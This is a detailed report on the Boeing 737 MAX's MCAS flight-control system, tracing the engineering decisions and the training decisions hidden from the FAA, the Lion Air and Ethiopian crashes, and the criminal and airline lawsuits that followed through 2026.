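Repeated MCAS commands were worse than a single one. The FAA explained that each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position, so several in a row could tilt it further than the crew could counter with the elevators alone. If a pilot's electric trim reverses 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree command, the stabilizer is 4 degrees further nose-down after four rounds, even though the pilot has responded every time.

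Boeing engineers had raised most of these dangers before the aircraft entered service:

- **December 2015:** an engineer who was also an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- **13 June 2016:** a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft at low speed.
- **15 June 2016:** an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was wrong.
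- **20 June 2016:** another engineer, asked whether the repeated movements were a safety problem, thought not, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim.

Two days later a review meeting decided to raise the angle at which MCAS activated so that it would not interfere with the test pilot's trimming. The attendees saw no need to redesign it for false readings, reasoning that other systems would react to the same fault and that the effect of MCAS was "small in comparison". They also decided against further flight tests. Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage with familiar techniques. An email about the meeting recorded that reasoning, but Boeing did not put it in the formal certification record.

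Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He was responsible for the whole design, but the engineers reported to the heads of their own specialities, not to him. That may explain why these basic questions about a system that could move the aircraft's nose by itself never reached him.

### A request to the FAA, three hours later

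The leadership meeting on 30 March 2016 was at 8 a.m., and at 11:16 a.m. Forkner emailed an AEG official and asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual and training material. He wrote that pilots would not notice it and that it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official agreed without knowing about the redesign.

The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew what his managers had approved that morning, though the timing looks damning. Leverkuhn and Teal said somebody should have told him, but neither was sure anybody had. Leverkuhn said he had not known about the request, and Teal said he did not recall whether he had known about it.

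Forkner's description fitted the first design, which worked only in a manoeuvre that airline pilots never fly, but not the redesign, whose speed range included take-off and landing. Boeing could still argue that the new version would act only near a stall, which is also abnormal, but that was true only while the sensor was working. A false reading could activate MCAS during an ordinary climb, and the manual had nothing to help pilots understand what was happening.

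Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the House committee in October 2019 that the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without overloading them with details. That principle is reasonable, since no manual can describe every line of software, but the 2013 notes gave cost as the reason for avoiding new names in manuals and did not mention the burden on pilots. The FAA also had reason to want a description of MCAS, because the rating from the 2012 test depended on pilots recognising the failure quickly.

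Boeing had earlier told at least one airline about MCAS. In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest a 75-page presentation on flight-crew training that included two slides on MCAS. The two presenters explained that MCAS moved the stabilizer automatically at high angles of attack and that pilots might see a small movement of the trim wheel. Southwest's pilots say they never received this information. Boeing later removed MCAS from the documents it supplied to airlines.

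### Who learned of the redesign

The U.S. Department of Justice stated, and Boeing accepted, that the company told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the wider range of MCAS but did not tell the AEG. The inspector general's findings on the airworthiness staff were more mixed. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quoted his report that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told his office they had not known.

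| Group | What it knew |
|---|---|
| Boeing's programme leaders | Approved the redesign, though Teal did not know some basic facts about MCAS |
| FAA flight-test staff | Knew of the redesign and saw it operate |
| FAA certification engineers | Key engineers said they did not know of the redesign |
| AEG | Knew only the first design until after the October 2018 crash |
| Boeing's technical pilots | Forkner noticed the wider range in a simulator in November 2016 |
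| Airline pilots | Had nothing about MCAS in their manuals or training |

Both accounts can be right, because the FAA's test pilots and the engineers who review system safety do different jobs within the same part of the agency. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020) reported that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the change, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or a preliminary safety assessment to include low-speed operation.

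The FAA also handed some of the checking back to Boeing. In 2015 it had kept approval of a stabilizer safety analysis for itself, but in December 2016 it accepted a revised version and delegated the approval to the unit of Boeing employees authorised to act for it. A month later it rejected a second analysis, on the automatic flight controls, because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the MAX on 8 March 2017.

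In June 2015, Forkner and other Boeing employees told the AEG that MCAS worked only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was accurate then. The group relied on that description when it provisionally set Level B training in August 2016. That November, Forkner discovered that MCAS worked in a wider range of conditions. He knew the briefing was now out of date but did not correct it. His messages and his later requests to delete MCAS from the FSB report became central to a criminal case.

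After the first crash, an FAA office reviewed how the agency had certified MCAS. Its draft report found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. If that was right, a manufacturer could quadruple a system's power without telling important engineers and still formally comply with the certification requirements.

### Airlines that asked for a simulator

The FAA's decision on Level B set a training minimum for American airlines. Airlines and regulators elsewhere could ask for more, and in 2017 some considered it.

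Forkner made his March threat to go "face to face" with regulators in reply to a Boeing sales director for Africa and the Caribbean, who had passed on an airline's question about the cost of training its crews. He wrote of a simulator requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." He also made a technical argument to the airline that was considering simulator training in June. He told it that once the engines were running, the two versions differed in only one procedure, because the MAX's landing-gear handle had no "off" position. He said he could see nothing to gain from three hours in a simulator.

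Forkner had known for seven months that MCAS could operate at low speed. His statement was defensible in the narrowest sense, because Boeing expected pilots to handle an MCAS failure with the runaway-stabilizer procedure they already knew. But an airline deciding how much training to buy would reasonably have wanted to know about a new function that could move the stabilizer by itself.

One of them was the Indonesian airline Lion Air. In a chat that June, Forkner complained that the airline might need a simulator "because of their own stupidity", and called its people idiots. Sixteen months later, a Lion Air MAX crashed after MCAS activated repeatedly. A simulator session in 2017 might not have prevented the crash, because the training material did not mention MCAS and instructors would have had no reason to practise its failure. But the session would have given the airline's pilots and instructors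 a chance to ask questions about the aircraft, which a computer lesson does not.

The customer that Forkner boasted of dissuading in December was also a foreign airline. He told his colleague that he had made the airline feel stupid for asking, and joked that he deserved $1,000 for every such call. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that an implied message from management led to his hard selling. He had felt pressure himself, writing in December 2014 that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders".

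In January 2020 Boeing apologised for these and other messages, calling their language inconsistent with its values. The next month Bloomberg reported that the company had put three of Forkner's former colleagues on leave. At least one of them had shared in the 2016 award for the Level B training.

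## 2018 to 2020: two crashes and the return of simulator training

On 28 October 2018 mechanics in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX because the captain's speed and altitude displays had been failing. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement, so it read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators could not confirm that the mechanics had properly done the test that should have exposed the error.

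### Lion Air Flight 610

On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran the whole time, and MCAS reacted to the false reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The pilots had never heard of MCAS, but they stopped it with the cutout switches and continued to their destination.

The crew reported some of the faults in the aircraft's log, but not the stick shaker or their use of the switches. They could not report that the two sensors disagreed, because the alert for that worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, though Boeing had meant the alert to be standard. The Indonesian investigators counted the missing log entries as a contributing factor, according to BAAA, an archive of accident records. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing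 737 MAX* reports that the investigators also thought Lion Air should have grounded the jet after the earlier faults, and that they found 31 pages missing from its October maintenance logs.

Flight 610 left Jakarta at about 6:20 the next morning with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer asked whether the captain wanted to return to the airport, but the captain did not answer. The crew began the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down.

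The captain reversed MCAS more than 20 times with the electric trim switches on his control column. He then handed the controls to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea at about 6:32. Neither pilot had recognised the problem as a runaway stabilizer, the failure that Boeing expected them to identify. Pilots usually learn that a runaway stabilizer moves continuously, but MCAS stopped each time the captain trimmed, then started again.

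Euronews (2019) reported that the investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. They also found that the pilots had managed the emergency badly and had shown the same weaknesses in training.

### What pilots learned between the crashes

On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin to add to their pilots' manuals, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive with similar instructions. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reproduces the bulletin. Boeing warned that with a faulty angle-of-attack reading, "the pitch trim system" could push the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time. Pilots could stop and reverse this with electric trim, but it might restart five seconds after they let go. Boeing told them to follow the existing runaway-stabilizer checklist and use the cutout switches.

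This passage described what MCAS did without naming it. Boeing named and explained MCAS in a separate message to airlines on 10 November. Neither Boeing nor the FAA required simulator practice. The FAA told Boeing to change the software, but airlines kept flying the MAX while Boeing worked on the change. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that MCAS could cause as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The House committee later released this analysis.

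Ethiopian Airlines added the bulletin to its manual and sent Boeing questions about it. Ethiopian investigators later complained that Boeing had not answered the questions that mattered for safety. They also thought the bulletin's wording could mislead pilots. Boeing had described a sensor failure "that can occur during manual flight only", but the sensor could fail at any time, and only MCAS required the autopilot to be off. A pilot could conclude that switching on the autopilot would solve the problem.

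### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019 Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. The account that follows comes from the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), published by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB).

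Just after lift-off, at about 8:38 local time, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The captain's stick shaker started, and his display showed a dangerously low speed. The autopilot engaged on his third attempt and stayed on for 32 seconds. The false reading made the autopilot lower the nose to gain speed. It also stopped the autothrottle from reducing the engines from take-off power, with no warning to the crew. The captain ordered the flaps retracted. The autopilot then disconnected itself, and MCAS activated.

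The stabilizer's position is measured in units. Boeing's neutral setting is about 4, and lower numbers push the nose further down.

| Local time | MCAS | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 8:40:00 | Moves the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds | The captain pulls back with a force of about 90 pounds, then trims nose-up for two seconds, to 2.3 |
| 8:40:22 | Pushes the nose down again for about seven seconds | The captain trims for nine seconds, which brings the stabilizer back to 2.3, and the first officer uses the cutout switches |
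| 8:40:43 | Commands a third movement, but the stabilizer does not move | Both pilots pull back to keep the nose up |
| 8:43:21 | Moves the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1.0 | The pilots, who have restored power to the motors, cannot stop the dive |

When Boeing certified the aircraft, it had assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The captain first trimmed 14 seconds after MCAS started, and the crew used the switches to cut power to the stabilizer motor after 38 seconds. By then the stabilizer was still far out of position, and they could move it only by turning a wheel by hand. The first officer tried for a few seconds and said it was not working. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed.

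About two and a half minutes after cutting the power, the crew turned it back on, probably because they could not hold the nose up any longer. The captain made two brief trim inputs, and five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time. Half a minute earlier, both pilots had read out a warning that correctly pointed to the left sensor. The aircraft hit a farm field at around 500 knots.

John Lauber, a former member of the NTSB, blamed excessive speed for the pilots' inability to turn the trim wheel. The Ethiopian investigators' analysis, reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, put more weight on the captain's pull on the column, which loaded the stabilizer. The investigators found that the wheel was extremely hard to move at both 340 and 220 knots and would have needed about 40 turns to reach neutral. If they were right,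 the pilots would have had to relax their pull and let the nose drop while already struggling to climb, which is hard to do for the first time in an emergency.

### The argument over the pilots

The Ethiopian investigators gave the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs" from MCAS, triggered by a false sensor reading. All ten contributing factors they listed concerned Boeing's design, assumptions, training or communication with airlines. These included Boeing's omission of MCAS from its computer course and its failure to design simulator training for the system.

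American and French investigators agreed that MCAS had played a major part. But the NTSB argued that the pilots could have recovered by using the electric trim fully and reducing engine power, and that the airline had not prepared them to follow the November instructions. The French BEA put the crew's first serious mistakes before MCAS activated. With the stick shaker running and the speeds disagreeing, the pilots should have switched off the automatic systems and flown by hand, using steps they were supposed to know by heart. Both agencies published their comments separately because the Ethiopian investigators had not included them.

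The agencies also thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, whereas the Ethiopians suspected a manufacturing defect. The cause matters for Ethiopian Airlines and Boeing, but not much for the dispute over training, because MCAS would have done the same thing in either case.

Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator for the FAA and NTSB, called the Ethiopian investigators' work "deeply flawed" in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Javier de Luis, an MIT aerospace professor whose sister died on Flight 302, feared the criticism would lead people to blame the pilots. He argued that no aircraft should crash because one sensor fails.

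The French and American criticism is fair in that the speed was too high before the pilots lost control and the first officer's instruments were correct. But the same faulty sensor had kept engine power from being reduced, set off a false low-speed warning and triggered the nose-down commands, and Boeing had never tested that combination. In September 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure when they make assumptions about how quickly pilots will react. The seven recommendations are on the NTSB's *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* page.

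### Would simulator training have helped?

Whether simulator training would have helped depends on what the pilots would have practised. If the FAA had required a simulator session in 2016, it would probably not have included an MCAS failure, because the agency's training group knew only the first, weaker design and had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Ethiopian captain's records show that such a session might have done little. He completed the computer course in July 2018 and then had checks in a MAX simulator on 30 September and 1 October, four weeks before the Lion Air crash. He had more simulator time in the MAX than the FAA required, but had not practised an MCAS failure.

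Practice with the failure itself has much better support. Indonesian investigators found that the lack of information about MCAS made it harder for the Lion Air crew to respond. Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist, recommended to the House committee that pilots practice handling the failure. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in 2009, told a House subcommittee in June 2019 that pilots should first face such emergencies in a simulator, and that reading about them on a tablet was nowhere near enough.

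The details of Flight 302 support the case for simulator training. In his first correction, the captain held the trim switch for two seconds, about as long as pilots normally do. In an engineering simulator, other crews instinctively held it for as long as they needed to, though they noted that this was longer than usual. In the pilots' stall training, the autopilot had always been on when the stick shaker started, so they had practised switching it off but not responding to the shaker during a manual take-off. A session on the November instructions could have corrected both habits. The NTSB's complaint that the airline had not prepared its crews is therefore also an argument for training.

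Training in the existing simulators might not have prepared pilots correctly. In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that its MAX simulator software had not accurately reproduced some flight conditions, and said it had corrected the software. The New York Times reported that the simulators had made the trim wheel too easy to turn. The Ethiopian investigators asked Boeing for sessions in simulators that could realistically reproduce a sensor failure.

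Sullenberger also tried the accident scenarios in a simulator. He said that even knowing what was coming, he could see how a crew might run out of time and altitude. His experience weakens the case for relying on training alone. The crew on the flight from Bali recovered from the fault without having heard of MCAS, but an airline needs every crew to be able to do so. Practice with an MCAS failure would probably have improved both accident crews' chances, especially Lion Air's, but a safer design would have prevented the emergencies.

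In March 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled on a challenge by victims' families to the handling of the later criminal case. The judges in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) gave a simpler explanation, writing that the cause of the crashes was "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. No investigating agency described the cause that way. Indonesian investigators named several causes, Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS itself and listed missing training as a contributing factor, and American investigators added the crew's handling of the aircraft. The judges were summarising the background to a dispute over victims' rights and did not examine the engineering evidence. Their explanation also fits the Lion Air crash better than the Ethiopian one, because the Ethiopian pilots had at least been told what the fault looked like.

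### The grounding and the new requirements

Regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere stopped MAX flights within two days of the second crash. The FAA followed on 13 March 2019, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested a link with the Lion Air crash. The grounding in the United States lasted 20 months.

Boeing gave up its central promise to airlines on 7 January 2020, when it recommended simulator training, along with a computer course, for all MAX pilots before the aircraft returned to service. It said public and customer confidence was critically important. Two months later, Broderick reported in *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* that Boeing would also add training on the manual trim wheel.

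In September 2020 the FAA tested the revised procedures and Boeing's proposed training with regulators from Europe, Canada and Brazil, using airline pilots with different levels of experience. The regulators concluded that pilots needed special training, including sessions in a full flight simulator. The FAA put this requirement in a new FSB report dated 16 November and lifted the grounding order two days later. The simulator exercises covered an MCAS activation, a runaway stabilizer that pilots had to correct with the manual trim wheel, and a false angle-of-attack reading at take-off.

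The legally binding changes to the aircraft are in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020):

- MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set period.
- It activates only once for each high reading, and it cannot move the stabilizer so far that pilots lose control of the nose with the column alone.
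- The two flight-control computers check each other and stop false stabilizer commands.
- The alert for disagreeing sensors works on every aircraft.

Airlines also had to separate some wiring, test the sensors and make a check flight with each aircraft before carrying passengers. The families of those killed on Flight 302 questioned whether two sensors were enough. The FAA answered that the aircraft could fly and land safely without MCAS, so the system only had to shut down safely when a sensor failed.

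The FAA now required that safety after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly pilots carried out an emergency procedure. Boeing had relied on a quick pilot response when it certified the original MAX. The FAA required simulator training for the redesigned MAX, which depended much less on pilots' reactions, although it had required none for the more dangerous original.

### What the savings cost

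In its results for 2019, Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at about $18.6 billion. This consisted of $8.3 billion in compensation and other concessions to airlines, $6.3 billion in higher costs of building the 737, and $4 billion in abnormal production costs that it expected while the factory was stopped or running slowly. The estimate did not include lawsuits or the value of lost orders.

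Under its contract with Southwest, Boeing would have lost between $280 million and $400 million if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. The estimated cost of the grounding was more than 45 times the higher figure. Even if Boeing had paid $1 million for each of the roughly 3,600 MAXs on order in 2017, the total would have been about a fifth of that estimate.

Paying Southwest the full $400 million would have been worthwhile on financial grounds alone if it had reduced the chance of an $18.6 billion loss by about 2 percentage points. Paying every airline at the same rate would have been worthwhile if it had reduced that chance by about 19 points. These figures exclude the 346 deaths.

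Regulators grounded the MAX because its design was dangerous, and most of Boeing's losses came from the long grounding while the company fixed the design. The comparison therefore does not show that simulator training would have saved Boeing $18.6 billion. Boeing could have avoided the danger by connecting MCAS to both of the sensors the MAX already carried and limiting how far MCAS could move the stabilizer.

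## 2021 to 2026: the criminal case over what the FAA was told

On 7 January 2021, seven weeks after the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again, federal prosecutors charged Boeing with a single crime, conspiracy to defraud the United States. A company commits this crime if its employees agree to obstruct a government agency's lawful work by dishonest means, even if they take no money from the government. In this case, the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) was evaluating pilot training for the MAX. Prosecutors did not charge Boeing with causing the crashes or with building an unsafe aircraft.

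Prosecutors suspended the case on the day they filed it, through a deferred prosecution agreement. In such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge and promise to drop it if the company keeps certain commitments for a set period, in this case three years. In return Boeing admitted responsibility, and did so again in a second agreement in 2025.

### What Boeing admitted

In its 2025 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two employees conspired from November 2016 to December 2018, partly for the company's benefit. The agreement's statement of facts doesn't name them, but its details show that they were Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, and his deputy.

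Boeing admitted that the motive was money, because Level B training made the MAX easier to sell to airlines that already flew the NG. In November 2014 the deputy wrote that nothing could jeopardise Level B. A month later, in his email about being blamed if Boeing lost it, Forkner put the cost to the company at "tens of millions of dollars".

The June 2015 briefing on MCAS was accurate when Forkner and others gave it. Boeing had widened the system's range by 16 August 2016, when the AEG relied on that briefing to provisionally set Level B. Forkner told colleagues that day that the programme's managers were "VERY happy", and noted that the approval assumed no significant changes to the aircraft's systems. On 10 November, while discussing a different flight-control change, he wrote that telling regulators about a new difference would be "a huge threat" to the training decision.

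Five days later he was flying a MAX simulator when it behaved as though MCAS were working at low speed. "Oh shocker alerT!" he wrote to his deputy, adding that MCAS was now active down to Mach 0.2. The deputy replied that they would have to update a description in the manual. Forkner wrote, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The deputy answered that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. The exchange supports Forkner's claim that he had briefed the AEG honestly in 2015, but it also suggests he now realised the AEG had been working from a wrong description.

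According to the statement of facts, Forkner then asked a senior engineer, who confirmed that MCAS could activate outside wind-up turns. When an AEG official asked about the simulator session, Forkner did not mention the wider range. The AEG sent Boeing a draft of the FSB report on 17 November. Boeing returned it on 22 November with Forkner's proposal to delete a reference to MCAS, "since it's outside normal operating envelope". He repeated the request on 17 January 2017. On 5 July, the AEG published the report, which specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS.

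The AEG had agreed in March 2016 to leave MCAS out. Boeing admitted that its employees deceived the AEG by continuing to rely on this agreement after they knew the reason for it was no longer true. After the Lion Air crash, the deputy told the AEG official that he had not known of the wider range either. He also let Boeing give the agency a presentation about the agreed deletion without disclosing the November messages.

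Boeing accepted that the crime had saved it $243.6 million in costs related to simulator training. That is less than the $280 million to $400 million it might have owed Southwest alone. The statement of facts does not break down the $243.6 million.

### The trial of Mark Forkner

A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021 on two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud. In the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, Assistant Attorney General Kenneth Polite warned anyone considering obstructing a regulator that the Department would "hold you accountable". Only the wire fraud counts reached the jury. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception, so prosecutors had to show that Forkner schemed to cheat Boeing's airline customers as well as misled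 the FAA.

The trial took place in Fort Worth in March 2022, before Judge Reed O'Connor, who also handled the company's case. The main question was whether Forkner knew about the wider range while the AEG was still writing its report. *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, a Seattle Times article published on AviationPros, describes the evidence.

David Loffing, who was the chief engineer for integrating the MAX's systems, testified that Forkner called him some time after the simulator session and asked whether MCAS now worked at low speed. Loffing said he confirmed that it did. Stacey Klein, Forkner's counterpart at the FAA, testified that Forkner "lied", never telling her that MCAS worked at low speed and repeatedly saying that pilots would never meet the conditions in which it activated.

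Forkner did not testify. His lawyers said he had learned of the change only after the Lion Air crash. Their one witness, the Boeing test pilot Barry St. Germain, said the simulator's behaviour was a malfunction, which Forkner had reported and Boeing had fixed. MCAS could not have activated in the conditions the simulator was reproducing. The defence also produced an engineering document that Boeing had sent to Forkner's group and never updated. Forkner's lawyer David Gerger said no email, text or memo showed that the phone call with Loffing took place.

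St. Germain's evidence explains the surprise in the simulator, but it would matter little if Loffing told Forkner soon afterwards that MCAS worked down to Mach 0.2, which by then it did. The prosecution therefore needed the jury to believe Loffing's memory of a call more than five years earlier, which outdated paperwork contradicted. That is weak evidence for a criminal conviction. On 23 March 2022 the jury acquitted Forkner on all four counts after deliberating for less than two hours.

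Forkner's lawyers had told jurors that he was a scapegoat for officials at Boeing and the FAA, as CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA* reported. An FAA test pilot had prepared slides calling the indictment misguided and a distraction from the engineering failure, though the defence did not need to use them. Richard Reed, a former FAA safety engineer, said Forkner was "certainly not innocent" but agreed with the verdict, and called him "a small tooth on a small cog". The scapegoat argument is strong on MCAS itself, which Forkner neither designed nor approved, but weaker on pilot training, because his job was to tell the AEG what it needed to know.

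The jury heard that Forkner was under pressure to save money, but any motive he had for hiding the change no longer mattered once jurors doubted that he had known of it. The trial never explored how management's directive to minimise training had affected his group.

### Why the admission and the verdict can both stand

Boeing admitted the conspiracy 14 months before the jury acquitted Forkner, and again three years after the verdict. The charges were different, since Boeing's concerned the AEG and Forkner's concerned payments from airlines. More importantly, Boeing's admission was part of a bargain and nobody tested it. Forkner's lawyers could not cross-examine the company about it. The agreement did not bind Forkner, who was not a party to it, but Boeing promised not to contradict its admission in public.

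Forkner's acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, which leaves open what he knew. Boeing's admission is weaker evidence on that point than a company's admission against its own interest would normally be, because Boeing gained a great deal by making it. The company avoided a trial, and the 2021 agreement cleared its senior management and attributed the crime to two employees well below them. The admission is reliable on what documents can confirm, such as the briefing, the messages and the requested deletions. It is much less reliable on Forkner's state of mind, and the claim that he knowingly hid the wider range remains disputed.

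Boeing had once attributed the November messages to a simulator glitch. The statement of facts does not quite contradict this, because it describes what Forkner "recognized as" MCAS operating at low speed.

### How the company's case ended without a trial

The 2021 agreement surprised the families of the people who died. In February 2020 the Department had told a representative of some of them that it was not investigating Boeing, and it later apologised for what it called an internal miscommunication. In October 2022 O'Connor ruled that the relatives were crime victims under the Crime Victims' Rights Act, because the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed them. Prosecutors should therefore have consulted them before making the deal. The charge had not linked the conspiracy to the deaths, but O'Connor reasoned that a fully informed AEG would have required training that could have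 saved the two flights, a claim no jury has considered.

O'Connor found that he could not undo the agreement, and in December 2023 the Fifth Circuit appeals court called the families' challenge premature. The agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight.

On 14 May 2024 the Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing had promised a programme to prevent fraud throughout its operations, but prosecutors found that it had not extended the programme far enough into its factories. Workers did jobs out of order, removed parts without recording it, and in one 787 factory stamped steps as complete when they were not. Boeing uses such records to certify to the FAA that each aircraft is fit to fly, so a false record could mislead the agency much as an outdated briefing had. The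 Department did not, however, accuse Boeing of a new fraud.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original charge. O'Connor rejected the plea agreement that December over its arrangements for an independent monitor, and later ordered a trial. Before the trial could begin, the Department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing on 29 May 2025 and asked him to dismiss the charge. Boeing promised to pay more money and to hire its own compliance consultant, who would report to the Department. The agreement was binding once signed, so the Department could not have prosecuted Boeing on the charge even if O'Connor had refused to dismiss it.

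The judge dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. According to the trade magazine FlightGlobal, he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of passengers, but that he had no authority to refuse the dismissal merely because he disagreed about the public interest.

The families appealed again, and on 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so there was nothing left in it to challenge. It also found that a video call in May 2025 had satisfied the families' right to consultation, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, objected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* that the same court had told them in 2023 that they were too early. His complaint is persuasive as a matter of fairness, because prosecutors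 broke the law on consultation in 2021 and no court ever gave the families a remedy. The judges reasoned that the Department had been free to negotiate a new agreement in 2025 and that the families should have directed their objections at that one.

The families asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling let corporate defendants exploit a loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused on 22 May. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, listed no petition to the Supreme Court as of its 24 July update. The families ordinarily had until 20 August to file one, and no extension could have run past 19 October. If they did not file, the dismissal is final, although the Department can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement. That agreement runs for two years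 from the date it was signed or the date the consultant was hired, whichever came later.

### What was new money

The Fifth Circuit said the 2025 agreement required $1.1 billion in fines, and FlightGlobal and others reported the 2025 sums together with those from 2021. The amounts in each agreement are as follows.

| Payment | Agreed in 2021 | Added in 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $487.2 million |
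| Families of those killed | $500 million | $444.5 million | $944.5 million |
| Airlines | $1,770 million | None | $1,770 million |
| Boeing's own compliance, quality and safety programmes | No set sum | At least $455 million | At least $455 million |

Only $243.6 million of the 2025 total is a fine. The new money for the families is about $1.28 million for each person killed. Boeing spends the $455 million internally and is allowed to count what it has spent since July 2024, ten months before it signed. The $1.77 billion for airlines may have added little to what Boeing would have paid them, since it had already estimated its compensation and concessions to them at $8.3 billion.

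The $487.2 million penalty is exactly twice what Boeing saved. Federal law allows a fine of up to twice the gain from a crime or twice the loss it caused, whichever is greater, and the Department used the gain. If it had proved that the deception caused just the $1.77 billion of airline losses, the maximum fine would have been $3.54 billion. That would have required showing that the lie to the AEG, and not the design of MCAS, led to the grounding. The families challenged the penalty calculation, but the Fifth Circuit accepted the government's explanation that the fine was the largest the Department believed it could obtain.

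### Airlines that sued

Some airlines have also claimed that Boeing deceived them. LOT Polish Airlines sued in Seattle in October 2021, saying Boeing had assured it that the MAX was safe and "essentially the same" as the NG. According to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Keeps LOT's 737 MAX Fraud Claims Alive*, Boeing argued that its contracts limited it to repairing or replacing defective aircraft. In October 2025 the judge dismissed the negligence and breach of warranty claims but left the fraud claims for a jury.

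LOT argued that Boeing had kept quiet about MCAS to avoid simulator training. Boeing accepted the facts it had admitted in the criminal case but denied defrauding LOT, according to a trial summary by Exlitem, a legal website. On 22 May 2026, after a two-week trial, the jury deliberated for three hours and found for Boeing. The Fifth Circuit refused the families a rehearing the same day. Catchpole (2026), reporting for Reuters, put LOT's claim at $153 million, while ch-aviation, an airline news service, put it at $250 million.

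The jurors found that LOT had not proved misrepresentation or concealment by "clear, cogent, and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than the usual one in civil cases, where a claim need only be more likely true than not. LOT also had to show that Boeing had deceived LOT itself, which an admission about the AEG does not establish. Other airlines therefore cannot count on the criminal case to win their lawsuits.

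Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air are still suing Boeing, which they say overstated the MAX's safety to draw them into a purchase. Riley (2025) reported in *Boeing Must Give Up 737 Max Docs In Jet Purchase Dispute* that a judge had ordered Boeing to hand over a decade of internal safety documents. In August 2026, the subsidiaries asked to question a former Boeing executive under oath about what top managers had heard during the aircraft's development, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*. That evidence could matter beyond the suit, because neither Forkner's trial nor the settled case against Boeing tested what senior managers knew.

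### Would it deter another company?

Prosecutors defended the 2025 agreement as a fair result that secured money and reforms at once and avoided the risk of losing at trial. They also told the court that the families of 110 victims either supported settling before trial or did not oppose the agreement, according to Fortune (2025). Those victims are about a third of the 346 people killed, and the figure does not separate families who supported settling from those who did not oppose the agreement.

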